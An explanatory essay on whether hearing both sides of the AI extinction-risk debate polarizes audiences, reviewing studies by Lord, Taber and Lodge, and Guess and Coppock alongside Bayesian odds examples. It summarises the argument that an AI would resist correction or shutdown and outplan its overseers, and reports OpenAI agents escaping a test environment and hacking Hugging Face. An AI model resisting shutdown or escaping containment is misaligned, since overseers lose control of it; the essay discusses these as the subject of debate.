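# Attitude polarization when audiences hear both sides of the AI extinction risk argument

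## What polarization means and how it differs from other changes of opinion

Attitude polarization occurs when groups that already disagree receive the same information and end up further apart. Psychologists have argued over how common it is since at least 1979, when Lord, Ross and Lepper described it in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, a study of views on capital punishment. The same question now arises in the dispute over whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, a newer subject with far less data. The public hears confident experts on both sides, sometimes within days of each other. Listeners might move further apart as a result, but they might equally move closer together, shift in the same direction or not shift at all, and telling these outcomes apart takes some care.

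### What audiences hear

The extinction argument is the case that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) presents it in five steps. First, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so it may pursue something they did not intend. Second, staying switched on and gathering resources will help it pursue almost any goal. Third, a system that can improve its own design might quickly become far more intelligent than any human. Fourth, it will resist when its makers notice the mismatch and try to correct it or shut it down, because it cannot achieve its goal if switched off. Fifth, it will by then be able to outplan anyone who tries to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the best-known version of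 the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They emphasize that engineers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can read, and cannot choose what drives result. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) illustrates this with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for seeking energy-rich food but produced a species that invented sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it.

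Most people hear a much shorter version of the argument. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". His words reached a wide public through reports such as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and his thread drew more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Coxon gave some reasons, including that such systems will soon be able to "hack anything", as quoted in PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. But much of the message is testimony about what insiders think, which a listener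 can believe or disbelieve without following the five steps of the argument.

A rebuttal is an argument that the extinction argument is wrong, weak or overstated, and most expert rebuttals target one step. Klainerman, a mathematician, objects to runaway self-improvement. He grants that present systems can modify parts of their own machinery, but says they come nowhere near a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the failures of AI systems so far can be prevented by better design. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that nobody has explained with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from motive to killing every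 human being. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the argument is supported by vague theory and parables instead of evidence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is milder. He thinks nobody yet knows how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a system with the wrong ones would win, or how society will have changed before the first superhuman system arrives, and he counts this ignorance against confident sceptics too.

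Ordinary people who reject the warning often do so for reasons that don't bear on how likely extinction is. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities reports the reasons Americans gave for disagreeing with the one-sentence statement of 2023. Of those who disagreed, 36% mentioned that other problems matter more, 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, 21.6% thought it no threat yet and 8.8% trusted that humans would keep control. The most common reply resembles what Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Neither strictly rebuts the claim that extinction is likely, because someone can accept that claim and still put climate change first, or resent the way technology executives use the fear. A listener may therefore find such a reply convincing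 without changing their opinion about the danger, and a researcher who measured only that opinion would not detect the reply's effect.

### One audience, four outcomes

The usual measure is the extinction estimate, the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment. It suits this dispute fairly well, because the two sides differ mainly over what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to compare arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that forecasts and claims about causes made up about two-thirds of the basic disagreements on existential risk, while values made up about a ninth. Estimates vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives more than 10% within a decade. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that the blogger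 Scott Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three, and Yudkowsky once told a journalist that his own chance of being killed by AI was 99.5%.

Suppose an audience has equal numbers of sceptics, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, and believers, who put it at 45%. The two groups are 40 percentage points apart, and the average estimate is 25%. Everyone hears a debate and then estimates the chance again.

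| What happened | Sceptics | Believers | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 45% | 40 points | 25% |
| Parallel movement | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 30% |
| Convergence | 15% | 35% | 20 points | 25% |
| Divergence | 2% | 48% | 46 points | 25% |

The average is 25% after both convergence and divergence, the same as if nobody had changed their mind. Only the parallel shift changes it. Net results, such as the vote at the 2023 Munk Debate on AI, therefore cannot show whether the two camps moved together or apart. A measure of spread distinguishes the rows above better, but it can miss other changes. If every sceptic rose to 45% and every believer fell to 5%, the overall distribution would be the same as at the start, although everyone had moved 40 points. To find out how each group moved, a researcher must record each person's prior view (what they thought before the exposure)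 and report the groups separately. Guess and Coppock (2020) do this in their experiments by dividing people into proponents and opponents based on a measurement taken before the treatment.

Even with the groups separated, the gap between them can widen when both move in the same direction. Suppose sceptics and believers both think a new piece of evidence is twice as likely to turn up in a world where AI is going to destroy humanity as in one where it is not. Probability theory then requires each group to double its odds. The sceptics' odds go from 1 to 19 (5%) up to 2 to 19 (about 9.5%), and the believers' from 9 to 11 (45%) up to 18 to 11 (about 62%). The gap has widened from 40 points to more than 52, which is attitude polarization by the definition above, although the ratio between the two groups' odds has not changed. A report of polarization should therefore give the direction each group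 moved as well as the distance between them.

Everyone in the hall also has a prior view, which is unrealistic for a subject this new. According to *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, genuine polarization is a shift from a moderate position to a more extreme one, and a shift from neutral to moderate should instead be called "articulating a position". People who arrive with no idea how likely extinction is and leave saying 5% or 45% disagree more than they did before, but only because they have formed opinions, not because they have hardened existing ones.

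### How each can happen without the others

Polarization is an outcome, while biased assimilation, a term that often appears beside it, is a way of judging in which people rate evidence as stronger when it agrees with their prior view. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) describes how this worked in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, searched harder for refutations and ended up judging those arguments weaker.

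People who judge like this do not necessarily move apart. A sceptic who already knows the rebuttals learns little from hearing one again, but an extinction argument may be new to them and, even heavily discounted, may raise their estimate from 5% to 7%. The outcome depends on the strength of the bias. In *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022), which combines an experiment on energy technologies with a mathematical model, people become more moderate after hearing conflicting arguments if their bias is weak and more extreme if it is strong, with a sharp transition between the two.

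Polarization can also occur without biased assimilation, as with the doubled odds. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports two studies that support the idea that people grow more extreme partly because they keep repeating their own opinion, which requires no new evidence.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. It is one possible cause of biased assimilation, but it is hard to establish from outside. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Someone who believes in the extinction risk may well see this as a machine slipping its makers' control. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the containment was badly designed. One of them may have wanted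 to reach their conclusion, but each interpretation also follows from what that person already believed about how such systems fail. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) argues that the pattern Lord and colleagues described is consistent with Bayesian updating, the revision of beliefs by the rules of probability, so two reasonable people can read the same article and move further apart in their views. Still, the experimental results in *When beliefs yield* suggest that the wish to maintain one's identity accounts for part of biased assimilation, though not all of it.

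Motivated reasoning does not have to polarize an audience. Sceptics and believers presumably both want to survive. If that wish made both groups favour the rebuttal, sceptics' estimate of the risk might fall from 5% to 3% and believers' from 45% to 40%, which would slightly narrow the gap between them.

The backfire effect is a narrower idea, in which a person's opinion moves away from the position a message argues for. For example, a sceptic might hear only the argument for extinction risk and lower their estimate from 5% to 2%. The term does not clearly apply after a debate, because the speakers argue in opposite directions, so researchers have to test for the effect by presenting one argument at a time. Backfire does not always produce polarization either, since an overheated warning could put off both believers and sceptics and lower both estimates. *Neutralizing misinformation through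 inoculation* recounts the standard example, a study in which American conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had held weapons of mass destruction after they read corrections stating that it had none. The same researchers did not find the effect when they tried again a year later, and *Processing political misinformation* reports no sign of it in two further experiments, so one should be slow to assume it in a debate about AI.

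Partisan sorting means that opinions on an issue come to line up with party or ideology. Suppose the Democrats and Republicans in the hall are spread evenly across sceptics and believers. If some people then changed their minds so that all the Democrats stood at 45% and all the Republicans at 5%, sorting would be complete, but the overall distribution of estimates would be unchanged. The divergence to 2% and 48%, by contrast, could happen equally within both parties and leave opinions on the issue unrelated to party. Sorting and polarization may still reinforce each other. According to *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), the growing correlation between opinions on separate issues may drive polarization, not merely accompany it.

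### Confidence and feeling

A person can become much more confident in an extinction estimate without changing it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked AI models for a probability of extinction or similar disempowerment and a 90% interval around it, and the same questions would work for people. A sceptic might begin at 5% with a range of 1% to 30%, and after a debate still answer 5% but with a narrower range of 3% to 8%. Confidence is only one part of attitude strength, which also includes how stable, important and resistant to change an opinion is. If debates made both camps more confident in unchanged estimates, their opinions would have hardened in an ordinary sense of the word, but a survey that asked only for the estimate would record no change.

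Feelings toward the other side are also distinct from opinions about the risk. LeCun told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about the risk and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "deluded". A listener could accept either judgement without the other, or could leave a debate with the same estimate of the risk but a better opinion of the people who disagree.

Groups can be hostile to each other even when they agree that AI is dangerous. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems, and many people who work on AI policy objected strongly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel as the start of an identity-based conflict between those most worried about AI's present social effects and those most worried about its future risks. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*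 (Häggström, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that the two communities "despise each other". Koçak and colleagues fear that the wider debate could develop in a similar way, with disagreements that evidence could still narrow turning into conflicts of identity and value.

### Four positions

Four positions differ on what happens when people hear or read both the extinction argument and a rebuttal (two-sided exposure). The hardening position is that people accept the case they already favoured, find fault with the other and end up further apart. The parallel-updating position is that arguments move people with different prior views in the same direction and by similar amounts. The weak-attitudes position is that opinions on AI extinction are too new, and most people hold them too loosely, to polarize much. The group-loyalty position is that people take the meaning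 of an issue largely from their own group, as Cohen (2003) argues of political partisans in *Party over policy*, so party and camp divide an audience more than any argument does.

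## The case that hearing both sides hardens existing views

The hardening position predicts that a fair hearing of both sides will drive people who disagree further apart. This is a stronger claim than saying that people are stubborn, because two people who ignored every argument would stay as far apart as they began. Lord and colleagues expected this divergence whenever people with opposite opinions read mixed or inconclusive findings.

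### The capital punishment study

Lord and colleagues first asked 151 Stanford undergraduates whether they favoured the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime and whether they believed that research supported their view. They then picked 48 with consistent, strongly held views, 24 in favour and 24 against. Nobody in the middle took part, so the experiment covered only the sort of people most likely to harden their views.

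Each student read about two invented studies. One compared crime rates before and after states adopted capital punishment, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it, as *Evaluating Pros and Cons* (1998) describes. One study found that the death penalty deterred crime, and the other found that it did not. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results. They also varied which finding came first.

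Guess and Coppock describe the procedure in the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). Each student first read a card that gave only the result of one study, then rated how far their views on the death penalty and on deterrence had shifted, on scales from −8 to 8. A second card described the study's method and some criticisms of it. The student rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining these ratings, and again reported any change of view. They then repeated these steps with the study on the other side.

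The students gave much lower quality ratings to the study they disagreed with. Proponents of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the opposing study −1.6. Opponents gave the study that found deterrence −2.1 and the one that supported their view −0.3. By the end, proponents said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

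Most of this split appeared only after the students had read details and criticisms of the studies. When they had seen only a bare result, both groups reported moving towards it, whichever way it pointed. Opponents moved 0.4 points in favour of the death penalty after reading that it deterred crime, and proponents moved 0.7 points against it after reading that it did not. But after reading the details and criticisms of the study that found no deterrence, proponents reported a shift of 0.7 points towards the death penalty. A debate on AI offers plenty of material for this kind of fault-finding, because each speaker spends much of the time criticising the other's case.

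### How a balanced debate could push people apart

People who hear a good argument for what they already believe have little reason to examine it further, but they search an opposing argument for flaws. They usually find some, since few arguments have none. They then remember one argument as sound and the other as flawed, and conclude that their own side won. They can do this without being dishonest, because it doesn't occur to them to search the argument they agree with in the same way. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) traces the bias to a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs.

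Take again a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and a believer who puts it at 45%. Suppose that the extinction argument, fairly judged, should double the odds a listener gives to extinction and that the rebuttal should halve them, so a fair-minded listener would end up where they started. The sceptic gives the rebuttal its full weight, but finds so many faults in the extinction argument that it raises their odds by only a fifth. Their odds go from 1 to 19 down to 0.6 to 19, or about 3%. The believer accepts the extinction argument in full and discounts the rebuttal to the same degree, which takes them to about 58%. The gap has grown from 40 points to 55, and a second debate of the same kind would move the two to about 2% and 69%.

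Neither person has shown a backfire effect. The extinction argument still raised the sceptic's estimate a little, and only the rebuttal lowered it. Evidence that backfire is rare therefore does not refute the hardening position, though evidence that both camps give each argument the same weight would.

### Guns, numbers and Iraq

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) acknowledge that earlier attempts to find polarization had mostly failed, which they blame on dull materials and crude measures. In their theory, people feel liking or dislike for a political topic before they begin to think about it, and these feelings then steer their reasoning, so an experiment that uses arguments that stir little feeling will miss the effect. They ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University.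 They took their arguments from campaigning organisations such as the National Rifle Association, and measured opinion before and after with six questions.

In one task the students rated four arguments for a policy and four against it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Although Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked them to set their feelings aside, students with strong opinions and students who knew a lot about politics rated arguments for their own side well above opposing ones. Both these groups also spent 25 to 50% longer on the opposing arguments. Students with weak opinions or little knowledge mostly showed little or no bias in their ratings. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge had students write down their thoughts, and the students wrote more thoughts about opposing arguments, almost all of them critical.

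In another task, the students chose to read eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with its source. Well-informed opponents of gun control chose, on average, six from their own side and two from the other. People at a debate on AI cannot select arguments this way, but they can choose what to read afterward.

Taber and Lodge then checked whether opinions had moved further apart. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments about affirmative action, two people who started one point apart finished about 1.27 points apart on average. The figure was 1.30 for students with strong prior opinions and 1.02, practically no change, for those with weak ones. Students who had rated the arguments with the most bias polarized, while the more even-handed did not. This is the best evidence for the hardening position, because Taber and Lodge measured opinion directly and tied the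 polarization to its proposed cause.

The evidence is still not very strong, because each of these groups had only about 40 people. On gun control, the corresponding figures were 1.15 for the knowledgeable and 1.21 for those with strong opinions, and both were significant only at the lenient 10% level. The least knowledgeable students also spread out on affirmative action, to 1.20, which the theory did not predict. No group answered the questions twice without reading arguments in between, so some of the spread may have come from thinking about the subject or answering the same questions again.

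Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether people who are good at reasoning are less prone to this. They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of numbers that is easy to misread. For example, if 200 cities ban concealed handguns and crime falls in 150 of them, while crime falls in 85 of 100 cities without a ban, the ban looks like a success to anyone who compares the 150 with the 85, or with the 50 cities where crime rose despite a ban. But crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 85% of those without, so the cities with a ban did worse. Some participants saw a table like this about a gun ban, and others saw the same numbers presented as a trial of a skin cream. The researchers also swapped the column headings, so that the correct answer favoured the ban or the cream for some participants and counted against it for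 others.

Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. Politics made no real difference to how people read the skin cream table, but it strongly affected how they read the gun ban table. Among people who were good with numbers, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics clashed with it. Among people who were worse with numbers, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate people did the hard calculation when the easy answer was unwelcome and stopped at the easy answer when they liked it.

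If that is right, a technically trained audience might be at least as divided over evidence about AI as a lay one. But the 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of 16 points, and later studies have not reproduced the extra effect of numeracy. Kahan and colleagues also did not test the effect of hearing both sides. They showed each participant one table and measured whether they read it correctly, not whether they changed their mind about guns. The experiment supports the claim that people read evidence in a biased way, but it does not test whether doing so hardens their views.

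The Iraq example of backfire comes from *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler's 2008 draft of an article they published in 2010. They gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news report in which President Bush defended the Iraq war in words that implied Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some also read a correction, a passage about the Duelfer Report, which had documented that there were no stockpiles. Nyhan and Reifler estimated that, without the correction, there was a 30% chance that a typical conservative would "somewhat agree" that Iraq had held such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion. With the correction, the chance was 52%.

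A second study, with 196 students, gave mixed results. Correcting the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue raised agreement with that claim among conservatives from 35% to 48%. Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research made no difference to liberals, the group expected to resist it. In the repeat of the Iraq test, which used simpler wording, the correction made conservatives *less* likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. It did backfire among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, but only eight people to the right of centre had given that answer.

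These experiments resemble a common kind of news report about AI, which quotes a warning and then a critic. Backfire in this case would mean that a believer gave a higher extinction estimate after reading both than after reading the warning alone. That is unlikely, given that later studies failed to find backfire.

### Why AI extinction might be a likely case

None of these experiments concerned AI. The argument for expecting views on AI extinction risk to harden too is that people have little chance to find out whether those views are wrong. Chess players and firefighters learn how far to trust their judgement because they soon discover their mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice with human extinction, and even the escape of OpenAI's agents did not settle anything between the two sides. A biased opinion can therefore last a long time without any fact plainly contradicting it.

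The length of the argument makes this worse, because small biases at each step compound. Suppose a fair judge would give each of the five steps in the extinction argument an 80% chance of being true, provided the earlier ones were. The chance that all five are true is about 33%. A sceptic who lowers every estimate by a tenth, to 72%, arrives at 19%, while a believer who raises every estimate by a tenth, to 88%, arrives at 53%. They differ by 16 points on each step but by more than 30 points on the conclusion.

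People also disagree about what the steps are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%. Soares listed things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. Each list treats a different outcome as the default. A listener used to one framing may think an argument in the other misses the point, and dismiss it without considering whether it is true.

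Both sides also have motives to keep their views. Engineers who build AI have salaries and years of work tied to the belief that it can be made safe, and people who have spent their careers warning about it have reputations and friendships that depend on the danger being real. If biased assimilation comes partly from the wish to maintain an identity, as *When beliefs yield* suggests, both groups should show it. Kahan and colleagues add a reason that applies to ordinary citizens. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, so being wrong about climate change does that person no harm, but disagreeing with friends about it may do a good deal. The same is true of most people's opinions about extinction from AI.

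These reasons fit researchers and campaigners better than the public. A person who first heard of the danger in last week's news has no career that depends on the answer, and their friends may have no opinion for them to adopt. Kahan and colleagues themselves say that very few factual questions become signs of group membership. The argument is most plausible for the few people who already know the subject well, but they have heard most of the arguments before, so a debate has less left to change. German experiments have since tested whether people judge evidence about AI in this biased way, but hearing both sides hardens views only if people's opinions also move apart.

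### Whether people moved or only said they had

In 1979, Lord and colleagues asked students how much their opinions had changed instead of comparing their opinions before and after the experiment. People find it hard to judge such changes in themselves, and a student who has just written an essay attacking a study that contradicts their view may report a shift simply to show which side they are on.

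Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) tested this in four studies in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*. People again judged essays on controversial issues in a strongly biased way. On capital punishment, they also reported having moved apart, especially if their opinions were extreme to begin with. But when the researchers measured opinions before and after, they found no polarization. On affirmative action, people did not even report polarization. The researchers also expected people whose views had really hardened to write especially forceful essays afterward, but those who reported hardening did not.

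In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao looked at individuals as well as the general pattern. They found that genuine polarization occurs after people read mixed evidence, but infrequently. Their results also suggest that thinking about the topic causes the polarization, even without new evidence. If so, thinking about AI risk might harden as many opinions as hearing a debate about it.

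The 1979 design could not have detected this because every student read both studies, so there was no comparison group that read only one or neither. Guess and Coppock consider this the more serious flaw, and they demonstrated it by repeating the experiment online in 2014 with 118 people, using the original questions and format. The table gives the old and new results. The first two rows show people's rating of the study that found deterrence minus their rating of the one that did not, so a negative number means they preferred the study that found no deterrence.

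| | Proponents, 1979 | Proponents, 2014 | Opponents, 1979 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rated quality | 3.1 | 3.2 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| Difference in how convincing | 3.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | 2.6 | −1.7 | −3.1 |

Guess and Coppock replicated the 1979 findings using participants' own reports of how their opinions had changed, and the reported changes were larger than in the original study. But they found no polarization when they compared the same people's opinions before and after, and they say no other replication with such a direct measure has found it either. They dispute the meaning of the 1979 results because other participants, whom they randomly assigned to different mixtures of evidence, moved in the direction of the evidence they received.

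Taber and Lodge reasonably argue that the failed replications could have missed polarization. People with extreme opinions often start at or near the end of the scale, where they have little or no room to become more extreme, and a single question is too imprecise to detect a small shift. Extinction estimates have the same problem. A sceptic whose estimate falls from 1% to 0.1% has become far more certain, but the estimate has changed by less than one percentage point.

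However, a lack of room at the ends of the scale cannot explain the result of the study closest to the AI case. Corner, Whitmarsh and Xenias (2012), in *Uncertainty, scepticism and attitudes towards climate change*, measured people's scepticism about climate change before and after giving them two newspaper editorials that made opposing claims about whether it was real and serious. As the hardening position predicts, people who were already sceptical judged the editorials very differently from people who were not. But both groups became more sceptical, and they did not move apart. A lack of room might hide movement outwards, but it would not make people who accepted climate change more sceptical.

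Biased ratings are about as well supported as any finding in this literature. Studies have found them among Stanford students in the 1970s and online participants in 2014, on subjects from the death penalty to the climate. Measured polarization is much rarer, and the best evidence for it comes from people with strong opinions and a good knowledge of politics. After a debate on AI extinction, sceptics and believers are likely to disagree about who argued better, and many are likely to say they came away more convinced. The students in 1979 said much the same, so such reports are poor evidence that anyone's estimate has moved.

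## The case that both sides' arguments move listeners in the same direction

According to the parallel-updating position, people dislike arguments against their own view and judge them harshly, but are still moved by them. An argument for extinction risk should therefore raise sceptics' and believers' estimates by similar amounts, a rebuttal should lower both, and the gap between the two groups should be about the same after a debate as before. Guess and Coppock tested parallel updating directly in three experiments, one of which repeated the 1979 study.

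### Three experiments

The first experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* was about gun control. Guess and Coppock surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in late June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. They had already asked the respondents whether they favoured stricter gun laws. A third then saw graphs, supposedly from an academic article, that supported gun control with figures on homicides, suicides, accidents and assaults. Another third saw graphs with evidence against gun control, and the rest saw none.

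In the second experiment, 1,169 people recruited online each watched two videos about the minimum wage. John Green, a popular video blogger, and Robert Reich, a former US Secretary of Labor, spoke for raising it, while an actor and an economics professor spoke against it. Some saw two videos on the same side, some saw one from each side, and a small group saw two dull videos about state wage rules.

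The third experiment used an updated version of materials from 1979. Nearly all of its 686 participants had clear and consistent views on the death penalty. Each read a randomly assigned combination of two research reports. A report could conclude that capital punishment reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the data showed no pattern.

The table shows how far each camp moved. The wage figures compare people who saw two videos from one side with people who saw one from each, and the death penalty figures give the effect of one additional report. All the estimates adjust for participants' backgrounds. The participant numbers above follow *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the article.

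| | Opponents, message in favour | Opponents, message against | Proponents, message in favour | Proponents, message against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws (percentage points) | +2 | −3 | +1 | −7 |
| Preferred minimum wage | +$0.60 | −$0.70 | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |
| Support for the death penalty (7-point scale) | +0.07 | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.33 |
| Belief that it deters crime (7-point scale) | +0.31 | −0.20 | +0.12 | −0.36 |

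Every group moved in the direction of the message, although several of the smaller shifts could be due to chance. Some groups moved further against their own side than with it. Among proponents of gun control, support for stricter laws fell 7 points after they saw the graphs against it and rose only 1 point after they saw the graphs in favour, the reverse of what the hardening position predicts. This is partly because about 93% of them supported stricter laws without seeing any graphs, so support had little room to rise.

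The claim that people move by *similar amounts* has less support. In dollars, proponents of a higher minimum wage moved more than twice as far as opponents. Going from two reports against the death penalty to two in favour raised support for it by 0.68 points among proponents and 0.23 among opponents, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But belief in deterrence rose by about one point in both camps. The extinction estimate is a belief about what will happen, so it is more like the deterrence question than the support question.

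Guess and Coppock count 24 such estimates across all their measures, of which 23 have the expected sign and 11 are statistically significant. The exception is a broader index of gun policies, on which views hardly changed in either camp. The tally is slightly weaker evidence than 24 independent estimates would be, because the same people answered more than one question. The effects on views of the minimum wage and the death penalty were somewhat smaller but still present at least ten days later.

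Averages can also hide individuals whose views moved against the argument they heard. Guess and Coppock looked separately at people with extreme opinions, people who considered the issue important and supporters of each party, and found no backlash in any of these groups. They acknowledge that this cannot prove backlash never happened to anyone.

### People who received both sides

Most of those results concern one-sided messages, but the experiments also included two-sided exposure. In the wage experiment, opponents, moderates and proponents who saw a video from each side all named a higher minimum wage than those who saw the dull videos, by 60, 46 and 49 cents respectively. All three groups also became slightly less keen on a raise when asked on a seven-point scale, although these shifts were small enough to be chance. The two answers conflict, possibly because hearing particular wages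 in the videos led people to name higher numbers, but on each question the three groups moved in the same direction.

One of the four two-sided pairings did spread opinions out. Preferred wages had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $4.28 among people who watched the older speaker from each side, compared with $2.77 among those who watched the dull videos. Guess and Coppock note that this would happen if views polarized, but also if some people moved much further than others in the same direction.

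In the death penalty experiment, the best comparison is between people who read one report from each side and people who read two inconclusive reports. The mixed evidence raised belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points among both proponents and opponents. It raised support for the death penalty by 0.19 points among proponents and 0.06 among opponents, whose support should have fallen if mixed evidence hardens views. But the experiment was not precise enough to rule out modest hardening. The reported margins of error allow for anything from the gap in support narrowing by a quarter of a point to it widening by half a point, on a scale where the two camps stood about four points apart.

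### The search for backfire

Research on correcting false claims also suggests that people rarely move away from the evidence. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, testing corrections on 52 polarized issues where backfire would be expected, and found none. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly changed beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. However, one of the two researchers told Poynter (2016) that people are "extra happy" to accept a correction when it contradicts the other side.

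Some of the backfire other researchers have reported may be measurement error. In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) link backfire to how consistently people answer the same question when asked twice.

Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, reassesses the backfire effect that he and Reifler had made famous. It appeared in only two of their five original experiments, and he now calls such effects "extremely rare in practice". He argues that false beliefs survive because the effects of corrections fade, corrections seldom reach the people who need them, and politicians those people trust keep making false claims. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the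 United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. A debate on AI could likewise shift both camps' views for a week but have no effect a year later.

Nyhan adds that people often accept an unwelcome fact and then interpret it to suit their opinion, for example when deciding whom to blame. A sceptic might accept that OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and blame the engineers who built it, much as LeCun did, without raising their extinction estimate. Corrections also deal mostly with matters people can look up, unlike the question of whether AI will wipe out humanity. This research is therefore better evidence against backfire than for equal movement.

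### How far the pattern extends

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) makes the general case that information moves different groups in the same direction. A 2021 draft of the book, which draws on 23 survey experiments, distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, that information affects everyone identically, from a weak one, that it never moves groups in opposite directions. Coppock gives up the strong version because a large enough experiment will usually find some difference between groups. He defends the weak version as what normally happens, but grants that backlash has probably occurred somewhere.

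The effects are small. A newspaper opinion article, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding typically moves people by about five percentage points. Ten days later, a third to a half of that remains. In the one study that followed people for 30 days, the effect did not shrink further after day ten.

Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby asked people to read an article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, called for a flat income tax of 14.5%. Among 860 people recruited online, the article moved Republicans 1.13 points towards a flat tax on a seven-point scale and Democrats 0.54 points. Among 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists, it moved Republicans 0.52 points and Democrats 0.29. Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained among the online Republicans and 58% among the online Democrats, but less than half remained among the professionals.

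Coppock regards this as clear evidence of parallel persuasion, and both parties did move towards Paul's position. But online, the gap between them also grew by more than half a point, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book, the political scientist John Sides asks whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other, or whether motivated reasoning is holding back the party that moves less. One possible answer is that equally strong persuasion can produce changes of different sizes on a survey scale, which is clearest when the scale measures probability.

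### Equal movement in odds

Bayes' rule, the formula behind Bayesian updating, gives a reason to expect people with very different opinions to respond alike. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A listener's prior odds are the odds they give a claim before hearing an argument, and their posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is the probability of hearing an argument this good if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing one this good if the claim is false. Listeners who agree on that ratio multiply their odds by the same number, even if their prior odds differ.

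Suppose an extinction argument has a likelihood ratio of 2, which means it doubles a listener's odds. A listener who starts at 50% moves from odds of 1:1 to 2:1, or 66.7%. One who starts at 2% moves from 1:49 to 2:49, or 3.9%. Both move up, but the gap between them grows from 48 percentage points to about 63. A rebuttal with a likelihood ratio of one half then returns both to where they started.

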